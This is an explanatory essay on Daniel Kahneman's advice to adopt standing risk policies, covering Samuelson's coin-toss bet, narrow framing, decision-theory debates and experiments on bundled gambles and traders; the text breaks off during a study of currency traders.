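# Kahneman's risk policies: standing rules for repeated gambles

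## Kahneman's advice and the bet behind it

A risk policy is a standing rule that a person or organisation applies to every risky choice of a given kind, instead of weighing each one afresh. "Never buy extended warranties" is one example. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, recommended such rules in the "Risk Policies" chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He thought that people who consider risky choices one at a time turn down too many good ones, and that this costs them a lot of money over a lifetime.

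The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails has an expected value of $50, which is half of $200 minus half of $100. Someone who cared only about expected value would take that bet, but many people refuse bets like it. They are risk averse, meaning they prefer a safer option to a riskier one with the same or a higher expected value. A common reason is loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, often about twice as much. Loss aversion is central to prospect theory, the account of how people actually choose between risks that Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky.

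The chapter's argument also depends on the distinction between narrow and broad framing. Narrow framing means judging each risky choice by itself, while broad framing means judging it as part of a set, by the set's combined outcome.

### Two decisions on one page

Kahneman opens the chapter with a problem that shows what narrow framing can cost. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report the answers of 150 students. The students read two decisions together, with an instruction to examine both before answering either. In the first they chose between

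- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing

and in the second between

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Each choice looks reasonable on its own. People tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, at least at moderate and high probabilities. 73% chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C.

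A student who picks A and D gets both outcomes, so their sum is what matters. A and D together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. B and C together give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. The odds are identical, and the unpopular pair, B and C, is $10 better whether the student wins or loses, so no preference for risk or safety can justify the popular pair.

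The missing $10 comes from the choice between the sure $240 and option B, which has an expected value of $250. A student who takes the sure amount gives up $10 on average. Option D is the same gamble as B with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes, so by choosing it over the sure loss, the student takes back the risk that he or she paid to avoid. Kahneman remarks that the premium for securing a gain and the premium for avoiding a sure loss come out of the same pocket.

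Tversky and Kahneman write that people shown the combined options always choose the better one. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) report in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* that when Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the problem with much smaller stakes and asked about the combined options directly, nobody picked the worse pair. People choose the worse pair because they don't add the options together unprompted, even with both decisions in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman also found the same pattern of answers in a scaled-down version with real money, so hypothetical stakes don't explain it.

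Kahneman generalizes from this that broad framing can never do worse than taking decisions one by one, if one ignores the effort. Five yes-or-no decisions can combine in 32 ways. A person who takes them one by one ends up with one of the 32, probably not the best. A person who compares all 32 can always pick that combination or a better one. But the comparison takes considerable effort. Kahneman says that even his two-decision problem takes pencil and paper, and in ordinary life the choices come up at different times, such as a warranty in March and an insurance renewal in October. A rule fixed in advance gets much of the benefit of broad framing without the arithmetic.

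### A coin toss at lunch

The chapter's main example is a bet that predates prospect theory. Paul Samuelson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had told him years before that a coward is someone who will not bet even when offered two-to-one odds and his choice of side. Samuelson made roughly that offer to some colleagues over lunch. They could choose a side of a coin, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. Prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, as Karl Whelan (2024) points out in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, so the equivalent bet today would be $2,000 against $1,000.

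One colleague, whom Samuelson calls a distinguished scholar with no claim to advanced mathematics, declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. But he said he would accept "if you promise to let me make 100 such bets". He reasoned that one toss was too few for the law of averages to work in his favour, but a hundred would make him virtually sure to finish ahead.

He was right about the odds. A hundred tosses have an expected value of $5,000. With 34 wins he collects $6,800 and pays out $6,600, so he loses money only if he wins 33 times or fewer. The chance of that is about 0.044%, or 1 in 2,300. Kahneman gives this figure, quoting the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler, along with a chance of 1 in 62,000 of losing more than $1,000. Rabin and Bazerman incorrectly give the chance of losing anything as 1 in 700. The most he can lose is $10,000, which happens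 only if he loses all hundred tosses.

The bundle is much safer relative to its size because the expected gain grows faster than the spread of outcomes. Each toss adds $50 to the expected total. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that total, is $150 for one toss, but it grows only with the square root of the number of tosses because good and bad results partly offset each other. After a hundred tosses it is $1,500. The break-even point is therefore a third of a standard deviation below the expected total for one toss, and more than three below it for a hundred. In dollars, the spread has still grown tenfold, a point Samuelson emphasized. He thought his colleague's answer was a fallacy and proved a theorem against it. Kahneman accepts the proof as valid but says its conclusion violates common sense, since no sane person would turn down the hundred tosses.

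Kahneman invents a simplified version of the colleague, whom he calls Sam, to show how the refusal and the acceptance fit together. Sam doubles every loss before he averages, so a single toss looks to him like an even chance of winning or losing $200, which is worth nothing.

With two tosses, Sam wins $400 a quarter of the time, wins $100 half the time and loses $200 a quarter of the time. He counts the $200 loss as $400, so it cancels the $400 win and leaves the half chance of $100, worth $50. He would turn down either toss alone but would pay up to $50 for the two together. With three tosses, the extreme totals, a win of $600 and a loss of $300, cancel again. The three-in-eight chance of two wins and a loss, which total $300, is worth $112.50 to him. The third toss, which would be worth nothing to him alone, therefore adds $62.50.

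| Tosses | Expected value | Chance of losing money | Worth to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | $50 |
| 3 | $150 | 12.5% | $112.50 |
| 4 | $200 | 31.25% | $150 |
| 5 | $250 | 18.75% | $203.13 |

Subtracting the average loss from the expected value gives the last column, because counting losses twice means subtracting them one extra time. The average loss stays at $50 or below while the expected value rises by $50 a toss, so Sam's valuation approaches 100% of the expected value as the tosses add up, even though his attitude to losses never changes. The chance of losing jumps at four tosses, a case Kahneman skips, because one win in three tosses breaks even but one win in four loses money. Over longer runs, the chance of losing shrinks towards zero.

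Samuelson's lunch colleague turned down a series of two tosses as well as a single one, whereas Sam would gladly have accepted two. By Kahneman's method of valuing the bets, someone who rejects two tosses must weight losses more than three times as heavily as gains. That is well above the usual estimate, but even such a person would find a hundred tosses very attractive.

### The sermon and its three limits

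Kahneman then addresses Sam directly, in what he calls a sermon. He sympathises with anyone who hates to lose a gamble, but tells Sam that this aversion is costing him a lot of money. "Are you on your deathbed?" he asks. Is this the last small, favourable gamble that Sam will ever consider? Sam will probably not be offered exactly this coin toss again, but he will meet many other attractive gambles whose stakes are small relative to his wealth, and Kahneman says he should see each of them as part of one large bundle. The colleague wanted a promise of a hundred bets before he would take the first. Kahneman's reply, in effect, is that he can already expect many bets over his lifetime, though they won't be identical.

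Kahneman wants Sam to repeat the phrase "you win a few, you lose a few". Its main purpose is to reduce the emotional pain of a loss. A person who can rely on it for that can also recall it beforehand, when deciding whether to accept a small risk with a positive expected value.

He attaches three limits to the phrase:

- The gambles must be independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another. Several investments in the same industry do not qualify, because they could all go bad together.
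- The possible loss must not make you worry about your total wealth. If you would take it as significant bad news about your economic future, the advice does not apply.
- It does not cover long shots, bets with a very small chance of winning.

Within those limits, Kahneman says that a person with enough emotional discipline will never consider a small gamble in isolation, or be loss averse about one, until they are on their deathbed, "and not even then".

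Kahneman expects readers to doubt that anyone could live this way, and he answers that experienced traders in financial markets do it every day. The experimental evidence he cites is less direct, since it comes mostly from students who took more risks and reacted less to losses after being told to imagine themselves as traders. He advises private investors to check their portfolios less often, and says once a quarter is enough. Someone who checks daily sees small losses about as often as small gains, and the losses hurt more. Bad news in the short term also tends to make people more loss averse, so an investor who checks less often will probably take more worthwhile risks and end up richer.

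### Deductibles and warranties

Kahneman then offers standing rules as a way to turn this attitude into a habit. One familiar rule is to always take the highest possible deductible when buying insurance (the deductible is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything). Another is never to buy an extended warranty, the repair cover that shops sell in addition to the manufacturer's guarantee. A person who follows these rules should expect to pay a whole deductible now and then, or to have an uninsured appliance break. The advice depends on whether the thought that the policy will almost certainly save money over the long run can dull the pain of these occasional losses.

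How much the warranty rule saves depends on what sellers charge. Rabin and Bazerman put the share of premiums returned to customers in claims at about 20% for extended warranties, compared with roughly 40% for travel insurance and 10% for rental-car cover. A household that turns down fifty $100 warranties over the years keeps $5,000 in premiums. The warranties would have paid out about 20% of that, so the household should expect to spend about $1,000 on repairs. On average it comes out $4,000 ahead, or $80 per warranty refused.

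Besides the average, the household wants to know how badly things could go. Suppose that each warranty covers a 5% chance of a $400 repair, which matches the 20% payout. Refusing a single warranty means a 1 in 20 chance of paying $400 to save $100, and the annoyance is easy to imagine. Over all fifty, the household would regret the policy only if it had thirteen or more breakdowns, and it should expect two or three. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of thirteen or more is less than one in a million.

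People behave very differently. Andrei Shleifer (2012), in *Psychologists at the Gate*, his review of Kahneman's book, notes that people pay many times the average payout to insure against small losses and to lower their deductibles.

Rabin and Bazerman are not sure that the limit about total wealth excuses poorer households from the rule, even though a $400 repair could be serious for them. Savings are the first and cheapest protection against all kinds of bad luck, and a family that keeps buying overpriced cover for its appliances has less left to pay a doctor's bill or avoid eviction. Rabin and Bazerman allow an exception for feelings. A traveller who would be miserable for a whole holiday without full cover on the rental car may be buying something worth having, even at a terrible price. Kahneman would first try to change the feeling. Neither argument applies to insurance against life-changing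 losses, and they think it wise for drivers to carry liability cover, although it too loses money on average.

The same arithmetic applies to organisations, with larger sums. Two chapters earlier, Kahneman imagines that New York City faces 200 frivolous lawsuits a year, each with a 5% chance of costing it $1 million, and that it could settle any of them for $100,000. In a single case, settling looks prudent. But settling every case would cost $20 million a year. If the city fought them all, it would lose about ten and pay about $10 million.

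### Timid choices and bold forecasts

Kahneman had long held the idea. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two opposing errors. People are too cautious when they consider a choice apart from the others they will face later, because they overlook how much risk cancels out across the set. They are also too optimistic about a plan when they forecast from the details of their own scenario and ignore the record of similar plans.

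Kahneman's remedy for the optimism is what he calls the outside view, which means setting aside the details of a plan and asking how similar plans have turned out. His standard example is a team he belonged to in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. In McKinsey Quarterly he recalls asking a colleague, Seymour, about other teams that had attempted similar projects. Seymour estimated that 40% of them had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

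In the book, Kahneman compares the risk policy to the outside view because both treat a single case as one of a class, the outside view when making a forecast and the risk policy when making a choice. He also thinks the errors they correct, optimism and loss aversion, each protect people from the other. Optimism keeps loss-averse managers from paralysis, and loss aversion keeps optimists from acting on every rosy projection. He adds that nothing guarantees the two will cancel out, and that an organisation able to eliminate both should do so.

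A risk policy can therefore do harm if a manager misjudges the odds. Samuelson's bet is favourable only if the chance of winning is above one in three. Suppose a manager believes that projects with the same stakes succeed half the time, but the true rate is 30%. Each project then loses $10 on average. A timid manager who refuses each one loses nothing, but a manager who says "you win a few, you lose a few" and takes on a hundred should expect to lose $1,000, and the chance of losing money overall is more than three in four.

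## Samuelson's proof and whether future bets count today

Samuelson's case against his colleague rests on expected utility theory, which the colleague said he accepted. Expected utility averages how much each outcome is worth to the person, while expected value averages the money itself. The theory explains risk aversion by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the more money he already has. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, gives the example of a man who owns $100 and whose utility is the square root of his wealth. If he refuses the toss, he keeps a utility of √100, or 10. If he accepts, he has an even chance of √0 or √300, which averages 8.66, so he refuses. If he owned $200, he would accept, because the toss would give him an average utility of 15, which is more than the 14.1 he would already have.

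### The argument from the last toss

The theorem concerns a person who maximises expected utility and would refuse a bet at every level of wealth that a series of such bets could bring him to. Samuelson proved that this person must refuse the whole series. For a hundred tosses, the proof goes as follows:

1. After 99 tosses, the colleague's wealth would be somewhere between $9,900 below its present level and $19,800 above it. By assumption, he would refuse one more toss at any of these levels.
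2. Adding the hundredth toss therefore lowers his utility whatever the first 99 have paid. If it lowers his utility in every case, it lowers the average, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100.
3. The same reasoning makes 98 tosses better than 99, and so on down to none.

Samuelson's own sketch of the proof started from the first toss, which he called an unwise bet that came with an open decision about the second. The philosopher Lara Buchak objected that someone who knows more tosses are coming may value the first one differently. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, shows that working back from the last toss avoids this objection. He also identifies the assumption the proof mainly depends on, Event-Wise Dominance, the principle that if you would rather not add a bet whatever the earlier ones pay, you should prefer the bundle without it.

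Samuelson thought that his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. Each owner becomes safer only if there are more owners to share the losses. The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the stakes, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. These have the same $50 expected value as the single toss he refused, but the standard deviation falls from $150 to $15, and the most he can lose is still $100. The theorem reverses when the stakes are small enough, because an extra dollar is worth almost the same throughout a narrow range of wealth, so anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet.

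### What the premise implies

The theorem is correct, but few people would call the person it describes sensible. In 2000, Matthew Rabin worked out which other bets someone must refuse if he refuses a small favourable bet at every level of wealth. Thoma reports that someone who refuses Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $200.

Let the $100 he stands to lose be worth one unit of utility. Since he refuses the toss, gaining $200 must be worth less than one unit. He would refuse again if he were $200 richer, so the next $200 must be worth less than the $100 just before it, which is worth less than half a unit. The $200 after that is worth less than a quarter, and so on, so no gain of any size is worth two units. But the first $200 he could lose is worth more than two units. The first $100 is worth one unit. The second is worth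 more than one, because if he were $100 poorer he would still refuse to stake another $100 on winning $200, and that $200 would include the first $100 he lost, which is worth one unit. He would therefore refuse to risk $200 on a coin toss for any prize.

Rabin's verdict on Samuelson's conclusion, which Stefánsson quotes, was that it "is counterintuitive because it is crazy".

Samuelson came close to a different explanation for such refusals in a footnote about Ulam's definition of a coward. He noted that a man who turns down Ulam's two-to-one bet might have a utility function with a corner at his current wealth, falling more steeply below that point than it rises above it. He dismissed this as a quibble, since Ulam could give the man a dollar to move him off the corner and then offer the bet again. That would work if the corner stayed in place, but in Kahneman's account it moves with the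 man's wealth. A loss-averse person who has just gained a dollar, or won $200, counts his next loss from the new position. He can therefore refuse a single toss at every level of wealth and still gladly accept an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $200.

The two men also disagree about which of the colleague's answers was wrong. Samuelson treats refusing one toss as a matter of taste and accepting a hundred as the error. Kahneman thinks the colleague was wrong to refuse the one toss, and he attributes the refusal to loss aversion combined with narrow framing.

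### When a long series becomes acceptable

Samuelson warned against applying his theorem too broadly. A long series might be worth taking if the colleague would accept single tosses when richer and if losses did not become infinitely painful when he was poorer. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross argued that accepting such a series is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

As a series of gambles gets longer, the chance of ending with a heavy loss shrinks, but the possible losses grow. According to Hammarlid's *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (2002), the series becomes acceptable if the chance shrinks faster than the pain of the losses grows. For Samuelson's toss, the pain must grow more slowly than a quantity that doubles with every extra $144 lost. Kahneman's Sam, who gives losses twice the weight of gains, easily meets this condition.

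Two later results seem to conflict. Both apply to people whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, which economists usually assume is true of most people. As they get richer, such people become more willing to take a bet of a given dollar size.

Whelan finds that such people become less willing to accept a bundle as it grows. He proves this for small bets and checks larger ones numerically, excluding any series that could use up a person's wealth. For example, if utility is minus one divided by wealth, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses, $435 to accept two, $580 for five and $1,103 for eleven. Someone with $420 would take one toss and refuse two. The higher thresholds partly reflect the exclusion. Eleven tosses could lose $1,100, so Whelan considers only people with at least $1,101, just $2 below the threshold. From thirteen tosses on, everyone rich enough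 to be offered the series accepts it.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its Theorem 1 applies to anyone whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. Given any two options with different expected values, such a person's expected utility will favour the one with the higher expected value if the options are repeated enough times. For example, Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the gamble has the higher expected utility after about 2,500 repetitions.

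The difference arises mainly because a losing streak at Samuelson's coin toss makes the player poorer and therefore more risk averse, whereas nobody can lose in Wilkinson's example. There, the number of people cured grows whichever option is repeated, and risk aversion fades as that number grows. Whelan stops the series before his money runs out, while Wilkinson sets no limit on losses.

The theorem in Wilkinson's preprint is too strong for bets that can lose money. Suppose a person's utility from a gain or loss of x dollars is −e^(−0.006x) − e^(−0.01x). His risk aversion falls steadily as he gets richer, but never far enough to make a single toss acceptable, so by Samuelson's theorem he must refuse every series of tosses. Wilkinson treats the worst possible total as negligible because its probability becomes tiny, but that total also gets worse with each repetition.

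The same problem affects everyone whose risk aversion falls with wealth and who refuses the toss today. They would be even more averse to it after losing money, so the pain of heavy losses grows faster than their probability shrinks. Even with unlimited credit, they would refuse any sufficiently long series. This doesn't contradict Ross because, as Whelan points out, Ross's conditions exclude such people. The conditions do allow for someone whose utility curve has a fixed corner at his current wealth.

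None of this is likely to describe the colleague. Whelan considers a person with $10,001, just enough to survive a hundred losses, and measures that person's risk aversion on a scale where the $401 example scores 2. The person would refuse one toss only with a score above 48 and accept a hundred only with a score below about 8.5, so no score would lead him to do both. Whelan concludes that the colleague was either joking or not maximising expected utility, and thinks loss aversion is the most likely explanation.

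### Bets that come one at a time

People are rarely offered a hundred tosses as a single package. Someone who would accept that package might still ask why tosses he may be offered next year should affect whether he accepts one today.

Thoma analyzes this using Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a theory meant to show that preferences like the colleague's can be rational. The theory values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives improvements less weight, for example with r(p) = p².

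Suppose that the colleague does this and that a dollar is always worth the same to him. The worst result of one toss is a loss of $100, and he has a half chance of doing $300 better. Squared, the half becomes a quarter, so the toss is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25, and he refuses. The value changes as tosses are added:

| Tosses in the bundle | Value of the bundle | Value per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
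| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $235.70 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $4,154.77 | $41.55 |

(Thoma gives $4,004.56 for the hundred tosses, apparently by mistake, but her argument doesn't depend on the figure.) In a large bundle, most of the increase from the worst possible total to the expected total is nearly certain, and squaring a probability close to one barely reduces it. As the bundle grows, the value per toss approaches the expected value of $50.

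Samuelson's proof doesn't apply to this person because he violates Event-Wise Dominance. The hundredth toss would be worth −$25 to him if he already knew the results of the other 99, but adding it to the bundle before he knows them is worth about $46.

Thoma then supposes that he faces one toss a day for a hundred days. If he is a "sophisticated" chooser, he predicts what he will do later and picks the best option given that prediction. He expects to refuse the last toss, so he refuses the one before it, and by the same reasoning he refuses all hundred. He would pay thousands of dollars to have someone force him to accept them. If he instead follows resolute choice, he picks the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, so he accepts every toss without paying anyone to force him.

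Defenders of theories like Buchak's often favour resolute choice because it avoids this waste. Thoma argues that it also removes most of the risk aversion they wanted to defend. A decision should take account of everything that would change it, which for a resolute person includes future risky choices. A lifetime contains a great many of these, and the average value of repeated bets approaches their expected value, so this person should accept nearly every small favourable bet, much as Kahneman advises. Wilkinson finds exceptions, mainly for high stakes and, without resolute choice, near the end of life.

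Thoma argues that if people could group their choices however they like, the theory would give almost no guidance. She imagines a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train that may arrive early or late, with the same pattern of values as Samuelson's toss. The commuter should cycle on both days if she plans two days at a time, but take the train every day if she plans three.

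### Whether a rule can bind

In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) accepts that the colleague should take future bets into account but denies that this will change what he does. A person can intend to accept next week's bet, but his future self will make the choice. Stefánsson treats the hundred selves as players in a game. The last one faces a single toss, dislikes it and refuses. The self before him foresees this, so he also faces what amounts to a single toss and refuses, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self, back to the first day. Each self does what he prefers at the time, and together they lose a bundle of bets that they all wanted at the start. Stefánsson compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act in their own interest ruin a shared pasture.

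Stefánsson thinks resolute choice doesn't solve the problem, because it can't be rational to act against what one truly prefers at that moment. If it were rational here, he argues, it should also be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Few people who recommend resolute choice for the colleague would accept that. But Stefánsson allows the colleague to change his situation, by turning the series into a single decision or paying someone to remove the option of refusing. The colleague's original request did much the same, since Samuelson's terms held him to all hundred tosses.

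A standing rule can help bind a person's later choices. A household that chooses a high deductible once a year has no further decision to make when the car is scratched. A rule against warranties is weaker, because the shopper can still buy one at the till. It binds only if breaking it has some unpleasant consequence, even if that is just annoyance at having given in. The annoyance needn't be great. With the values in the table, the last toss alone is worth −$25, so a person who would pay more than $25 to avoid breaking the rule will accept that toss. At the toss before, he can count on accepting the last one, and adding the current toss raises the total value from −$25 to −$12.50. He therefore accepts it without any help from the rule, and does the same at every earlier toss.

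Stefánsson's argument also depends on there being a known last bet. Thoma points out that if every bet might be followed by another, there is no final refusal to reason back from. Suppose there is always an even chance of one more toss, and the person with Buchak's preferences expects to accept every toss he is offered. Accepting the present toss then improves his prospects by about $8. But if he expects to refuse all later tosses, the present one is worth −$25 to him, as a single toss would be, and he should refuse it too. Accepting and refusing can therefore both be self-sustaining habits, and a rule of accepting that he trusts himself to follow gives him a reason to expect the better habit, which is to accept. An open-ended series is closer to ordinary life than one of exactly a hundred tosses, since people rarely know which small gamble will be their last.

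### Whose choices form the bundle

So far, the person who chooses the policy also collects all the wins and losses. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) considers machines that make risky decisions on people's behalf, such as self-driving cars, trading programs and robots that decide whether a patient's symptom warrants an alarm. A user may see one such decision where the designer sees thousands. If the machine acts for the user, it should follow considered human judgement about the single case, which is often risk averse. If it acts for the designer or a regulator, Thoma argues, it should be risk neutral, because that will almost certainly produce better total results.

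Samuelson's point about insurance applies here too. Suppose a designer programs ten thousand trading agents to accept his coin toss once each, for ten thousand different owners. Together the owners can expect to gain $500,000, with a negligible chance of an overall loss. But about five thousand of them will each lose $100, and unless the owners share their winnings, adding more owners does not reduce any one owner's risk. Thoma notes that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they did not design and that only the designer's wider view can justify.

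## What experiments show about bundled bets and the trader's outlook

Kahneman bases his advice on two assumptions, that people frame risky choices narrowly and that they choose better when they consider them together. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, tested the first assumption by repeating Tversky and Kahneman's two-decision problem for real money. In their experiment, 28% of participants chose a combination plainly worse than another on offer. The share was higher in a representative survey with large hypothetical stakes.

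These figures understate how common narrow framing is, because someone who likes to gamble in both decisions ends up with a defensible pair without considering them together. Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a model to the survey answers and estimated that more than 80% of people frame narrowly, with little variation by personal characteristics. When they presented the options already combined, the bad choices became much rarer.

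They also proved that almost any narrow framer will make this mistake in some simple pair of decisions, choosing a plainly worse combination. The exception is a person whose aversion to a bet of a given dollar size is the same at every level of wealth. Winning or losing one bet doesn't affect whether that person wants another, so judging independent bets separately does no harm.

### Seeing the totals

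Bundling bets doesn't mean that people will add them up correctly. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, asked three groups about taking Samuelson's toss once and a hundred times. Rabin and Bazerman report these results:

| Group | Would take one toss | Would take a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Evening MBA students | 64% | 75% |
| Coffee shop visitors | 43% | 66% |
| Undergraduates | 77% | 50% |

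The undergraduates became less willing to bet as their chance of losing fell almost to zero. Benartzi and Thaler then offered undergraduates a series of 150 small gambles for real money. The series paid $6 on average and had a 1 in 300 chance of an overall loss, but only 49% accepted it. On average, participants thought the chance of an overall loss was one in four. When they saw a chart of the possible totals, 90% accepted.

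*A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) treats this mistake as part of a general bias. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long run of fair tosses will almost certainly be close to half. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked people how likely it was that between 45% and 55% of tosses would be heads. The median answer was about one in five, whether there were 10 tosses, 100 or 1,000. That is nearly right for 10 tosses, where the true chance is about one in four, but for 1,000 tosses the result is almost certain.

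In the model, a person who knows that a coin is fair still expects each run of tosses to have its own underlying rate of heads, picked by chance from a spread around 50%. More tosses can't fully reassure him, because the whole run might have a bad rate. The parameter ψ sets the width of the spread, with lower values making it wider. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that ψ is between 7 and 15.

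With ψ at 10, this person would estimate a 16% chance of losing money on Samuelson's hundred tosses, when the actual chance is 0.044%. Even for an endless series, he would estimate 14%. The model also comes close to Benartzi and Thaler's result. If each of the 150 gambles has a 90% chance of winning ten cents and a 10% chance of losing fifty, as in a later replication, he would estimate a 19% chance of losing overall, compared with the participants' one in four.

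Misjudged odds don't fully explain why people refuse. If Kahneman's Sam, who counts losses twice, believed that 16% figure, he would still value the hundred tosses at about $4,650. People who turn down such a series may be reacting to the chance of a loss without weighing it against the likely gain. Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, had business graduate students judge gambles played once, five times or fifty times. The students correctly expected the spread of outcomes to grow with the number of plays, but their judgments of risk had little to do with that spread and were related to how likely they thought a loss was.

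In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin paid participants for accurate answers and again found that they underestimated how often large samples of coin flips come out close to 50% heads. But the researchers concluded that the bias may be less stable than earlier studies had suggested.

A chart of possible totals does the arithmetic for people. In *Is broad bracketing always better?*, Webb and Shu (2017) asked whether this is why such charts help, or whether a reminder that the bet repeats would help as much. They assigned 291 online participants to one of three formats. One group read a description, such as 120 plays of an even chance to win 25 cents or lose 15. Another read the description and saw 120 blocks of coloured dots, one per play. The third saw a chart of the possible totals. The alternative was always a sure amount, which was less than the gamble's average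 result if the gamble was favourable and more if it was not.

| Share choosing the gamble | Description | Description and dots | Chart of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable gambles | 63.0% | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Unfavourable gambles with some wins | 41.7% | 44.9% | 12.0% |
| Gambles with only losses | 36.5% | 41.4% | 9.5% |

The dots made no significant difference, so knowing that a bet will repeat isn't enough to change people's choices. The chart made people bolder with good gambles and more cautious with bad ones. The added caution matters for rules about lottery tickets and other bets that lose money on average, because the better policy is to refuse them.

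Webb and Shu's other study, with 144 people, gives some reason for caution about the jump to 90%. In it, 77% of participants took a favourable gamble when the chart left out totals with less than a 1% chance, but only 65% did when it included the rare losses. Webb and Shu had copied the omission from Benartzi and Thaler, whose participants may therefore have accepted partly because they couldn't see any losses.

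Repetition also doesn't remove some well-known inconsistencies. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 2,391 people. In one problem, people often take a sure $60 over an 80% chance of $100, but choose a 20% chance of $100 over a 25% chance of $60. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option is better.

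Over a hundred plays, the sure option pays $6,000, while the riskier one averages $8,000 and has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending up behind. A hundred plays made the inconsistent pattern less common, but in studies where each person answered both problems, it was still almost always the most common pattern. Neither prompts to think about the long run nor skill with numbers made a reliable difference.

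### Thinking like a trader

*Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion* (Sokol-Hessner et al., 2009) is the closest test of whether the thought "you win a few, you lose a few" can dull the pain of losing. Participants chose repeatedly between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, with real money at stake. For some choices, the researchers told them to treat each one as if it were the only one. For the others, the instructions were to imagine being a trader building a portfolio, for whom a single loss mattered little if the trader came out ahead overall.

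The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to losses, and found that this weight fell when people thought like traders. They also measured arousal through skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Dollar for dollar, losses aroused people more than gains did, and those with the largest difference were also the most loss averse. The trader instruction reduced the difference, mainly by weakening the response to losses. Sweating is hard to fake, so this result makes it less likely that participants were just making the choices they thought the researchers wanted.

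The experiment can't show that the outlook lasts, because participants made their choices just after hearing the instruction. Kahneman wants people to remember it months later, when they're facing a salesman. The instruction also combined playing the part of a trader with seeing each choice as one of many, so it's hard to tell which mattered.

The amount of loss aversion that a policy has to correct also varies. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) note that loss aversion is generally stronger when the stakes are large and the choice is not repeated. Experience reduces it without removing it, and people may be less loss averse on average in places such as casinos. This variation makes a considerable difference to the advice, because someone who weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, rather than the usual two times or so, would already accept Samuelson's single toss without a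 policy.

### What professional traders do

Experiments give less support to Kahneman's claim that experienced traders live by this outlook. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) compared 54 people from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. People with myopic loss aversion are loss averse and evaluate their results often, so they notice many small losses. Haigh and List expected the professionals to show much less of it.

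In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units and could bet any part of them. The bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. Some participants bet one round at a time and saw each result. Others fixed their bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. A unit was worth one cent to students and four cents to traders.

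Students bet an average of 51 units when they saw each result separately and 62.5 when they saw results in threes. Traders averaged 45 and 75, so they were more sensitive than students to how the results were presented. When traders later bet their own winnings, they staked less than 40% of them when they saw each result separately and about 60% when they saw results in threes.

Haigh and List's explanation is that loss aversion makes three rounds together look better than one. They calculate that a single round appeals to anyone who weights losses less than 1.25 times as heavily as gains, while three rounds appeal to anyone with a weight below 1.56. But this can't fully explain the results, because in such a simple model people bet everything or nothing, and a person with the usual weight of two would never bet. To produce the traders' 30-unit increase, about 30% of them would need weights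 in the narrow range between 1.25 and 1.56.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since those who saw fewer results had fewer chances to change their bets. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) separated the two in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, a study of 151 professional currency traders who thought they were testing a new trading platform. All of them could trade at any time over two weeks, but one group saw prices every second and the other every four hours.

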